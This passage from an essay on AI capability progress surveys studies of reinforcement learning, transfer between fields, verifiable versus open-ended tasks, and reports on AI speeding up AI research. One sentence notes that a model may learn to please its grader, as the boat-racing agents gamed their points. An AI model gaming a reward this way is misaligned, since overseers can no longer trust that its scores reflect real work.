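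Developers decide how much of this reasoning to allow when people use the model. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3's Deep Think mode used 138,000 on the same puzzle. They also observed that higher reasoning settings use more tokens even when a puzzle doesn't require them.

Engineers still write the harness more directly than any other part of the system. They choose the tools, the rules for keeping notes and the actions that need a person's permission. These choices can change a score enormously, as they did on the ARC games. In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the harnesses they had seen for refining answers were specific to one domain, and that they expected companies to build general versions into their products.

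### One system or many services?

In 2019, before anyone had built a system like this, Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general ability would come from a collection of services. Developers would build systems for bounded tasks such as translation, design and planning, and would automate more and more of the work of building them. Eventually there would be a service for almost any task, including developing new services. The collection would be generally intelligent, even if no single agent in it was.

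In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo described two ways an AI system could come to do many tasks. It might train on every task it has to do, or it might train on some and generalise to others with little further training. He compared the first approach to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a separate device for each use. He thought this approach would work for many tasks, but not for a job like running a company. A chief executive hires people, sets strategy and writes speeches, and each decision depends on the industry, the staff and the state of the world. Nobody could collect enough examples of every combination, so a system would have to use abilities it had learned from other tasks.

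AI systems in 2026 combine elements of these expectations. A single network translates, writes code and plans journeys, which Drexler didn't expect to be the main pattern. Its basic breadth comes from pretraining, as Ngo's second route suggests. But developers then build more than a thousand training environments, and much of that work looks like training for one task after another. Drexler's picture fits the harness better than the network, since a product may run several copies of a model with different instructions and connect them to search engines and other programs.

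A single network that performs many tasks could still have only a collection of narrow skills. Whether it does depends on whether practising some tasks also improves its performance on others, and on how much ability it had already gained from pretraining.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 2% of tries. If the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

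$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. A test that allows only one try would suggest that the model can't solve the problem, even though the solution is within its range.

Reinforcement learning could raise the success rate on this problem to 90% without adding anything new. It could even make the range smaller. In the following example, a model practises on two problems, gets much better at one, and loses the other:

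| | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: 2% on each problem | 2% | 99% |
| After training: 90% on one, 0% on the other | 45% | 50% |

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared pretrained models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions did better with one try, but the pretrained models caught up and then solved more problems with tens or hundreds of tries. The pretrained models were also already fairly likely to produce the trained models' successful reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mostly bring out existing abilities. By contrast, a model could go beyond its original range by imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

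In a separate 2025 experiment, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something already in the model. Random rewards did little or nothing for other families of models, and another team found signs that Qwen had seen the test's questions in pretraining.

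But repeated sampling can exaggerate what a pretrained model knows. In one popular competition, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. In 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a try as successful only if the reasoning was also correct, and by that measure the trained models kept their lead even with many tries. Luck doesn't explain all of the pretrained models' success, though, because Yue's team had read some of their solutions to hard problems and found correct reasoning among them.

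The training in Yue's comparison may also have been too short or too narrow. Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. On some puzzles, the original model failed every time, even with many tries, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. In mathematics, where it was already strong, longer training sometimes brought no gain when the models were allowed many tries per problem. The original model had already been trained to imitate R1's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add to a model that had only been pretrained.

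A model that always fails gets no useful signal from reinforcement learning. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 28% of the time, and training can build on those. At a rate of one in a million, a group almost never contains any. Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) got around this by first giving partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests. After a long period with hardly any complete solutions, the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100% on problems that the original model had never solved in 128 tries. Reinforcement learning found these solutions with the help of partial rewards that people had designed.

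Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine what it knows. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented string operations with meaningless names. One might reverse a string and another might add an x, so applying both to "cat" gives "tacx". Practising pairs of operations enabled the model to handle longer chains it hadn't practised. Neither more practice on single operations nor training to imitate correct solutions to the pairs did this. The skill also carried over to a different kind of problem, as long as the model knew that problem's basic operations.

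Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning increased the number of problems a model could solve in 128 tries, but only when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. For reinforcement learning to extend a skill to a new kind of setting, that setting had to appear in around 1% of the pretraining text.

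On long tasks, adding an ability is hard to distinguish from bringing out an existing one. If a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 tries. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of tries. The model could already do each step at the lower rate, but it would almost never finish the proof. Yue's findings are therefore compatible with large practical gains, including some of the mathematical results of 2026, but they suggest that pretraining deserves more of the credit for the model's ability to do the individual steps.

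### Practice in one field, performance in another

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) tested how well training carries over to a changed rule. They trained a model to follow directions through a city using north, south, east and west, then tested it with turns such as left and right. Before this training, the model chose the right action 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while training on correct examples lowered it to 1.3% because the model learned a habit that worked only under the old rule.

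Transfer between whole fields is less certain. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than twenty open models that had been given extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that improved in mathematics gained little elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, once with reinforcement learning and once by having it imitate written solutions. With reinforcement learning, its gains carried over to other reasoning and to tasks that don't involve reasoning. With imitation, it often got worse outside mathematics.

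Whether reinforcement learning in one field improves a model's performance in another seems to depend on pretraining. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in six fields. Mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved even when the models were trained in another field. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved little unless the models were trained on those tasks directly.

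In DeepSeek's experiments with V3.2, practice in generated environments improved the model's scores on three held-out tests with unfamiliar tools. Practice limited to coding and search did not improve those scores. So environments can teach skills that apply beyond them, but variety matters, and coding and search alone didn't provide enough. These are all studies of open models from 2025. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading model of late 2026.

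### Knowledge and exact feedback

The ARC Prize Foundation proposed that such training lets a reasoning model automate a field if its pretraining covered the field well enough and it gets exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. On this view, models' abilities seem "jagged", or unexpectedly uneven, because models still depend on training for particular tasks, although the training data now consist of reasoning instead of answers.

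Collecting the knowledge and building the checkers takes skilled work, so the foundation expected AI to advance first in fields where the results justify that work. Chollet and colleagues cite a system that pairs a generator with a verifier and produced a new result in quantum physics. They think AI research needs new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

The rule fits much of the evidence on transfer and explains why systems improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. But it looks too strict as a statement of what is necessary. GPT-6 Astra mastered the private ARC games, whose designers had tried to remove every use for prior knowledge, though it may have trained on similar games.

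Psychologists have found that people reason better about familiar situations, which conflicts with the foundation's claim that human reasoning, unlike that of models, "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule says that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Asked which cards could break the rule, only about one person in ten correctly picks A and 7. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox kept the logic the same but changed the rule to one about the drinking age, with each card showing either what a person was drinking or how old they were. About three quarters of their participants knew to check the beer drinker and the underage person. People may depend on knowledge less than models do, but the difference is one of degree.

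### Work that is hard to check

Exact feedback is the harder condition to meet outside mathematics and code. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results. In their own project, agents attempted open-ended research and expert reviewers rejected the papers, though the agents worked on only two research questions.

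METR's latest evaluation includes both kinds of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling every four months. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

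*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) objects that critics mistake weak performance for slow improvement. Todd estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. On a set of more than a thousand conceptual arguments, their scores have moved steadily closer to experts' since 2023 and would match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend held. On realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

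Both sides could be right about the trend. Suppose the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, for both checkable and open-ended tasks, but open-ended tasks are two years, or six doublings, behind. When models can do checkable tasks that take a person 64 hours, they can do open-ended ones that take an hour. A year later, the figures are 512 hours and 8 hours. The lag is still two years, but the difference has grown from 63 hours to 504.

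Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods still work when feedback is slow. This is plausible, since a panel can grade an essay, and so can another model using a list of criteria. But these grades cost more and are less accurate, and a model may learn to please the grader, as the boat-racing agents learned to collect points.

Some of Todd's evidence is weaker than the rest. One benchmark of "research taste" measures how well a model's choice of experiments improves a result, which can be checked. Books written partly by AI account for about 10% of book revenue, by Todd's figures, but sales don't measure quality. The scores on conceptual arguments are more relevant to the dispute because they show improvement where there is no exact checker, though they don't show whether it comes from transfer, better pretraining or direct practice on human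 grades.

### What Google DeepMind credits

If AI systems could do the engineering in this pipeline themselves, its dependence on people would matter less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computation and to investment in the organisation.

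In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, which he called a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. موريس (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, also reports him saying that nothing big had changed overnight, and that investments the lab had decided on six or seven months earlier had gradually produced results.

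The statements don't have to conflict. If writing code takes 20% of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole project still takes 84% as long as before. A manager could reasonably call that help important, while a safety team might find no significant acceleration. DeepMind also released more models between the two statements. But the executive gave no measurements in the interview and was promoting new products, so the October report is the better evidence.

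Progress may differ between companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, but it had no decisive evidence.

### Which scaling claim does practice test?

No leading product tests the strong scaling claim, because all of them go through much more than pretraining. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which suggests that it is a cheaper way to gain ability than further pretraining, but doesn't show what a far larger pretrained model could do. Work on repeated sampling supports the claim a little, since pretrained models can solve many problems over many tries that they fail on a single try. But finding the five or so good answers among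 256 requires a checker, and on long tasks even thousands of tries may not produce a good answer.

Practice tests the broad claim more directly, and so far the methods have kept working as developers apply them to more kinds of task. The difficulty is how much the result depends on the people who choose the tasks and write the checkers. If every new field needs its own environments, the resulting system would resemble the hypothetical product trained on every item in a test battery, which was broad by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but barely intelligent by Chollet's. The transfer experiments suggest this isn't quite the case, because gains do spread to other fields, most easily to those that pretraining already covers.
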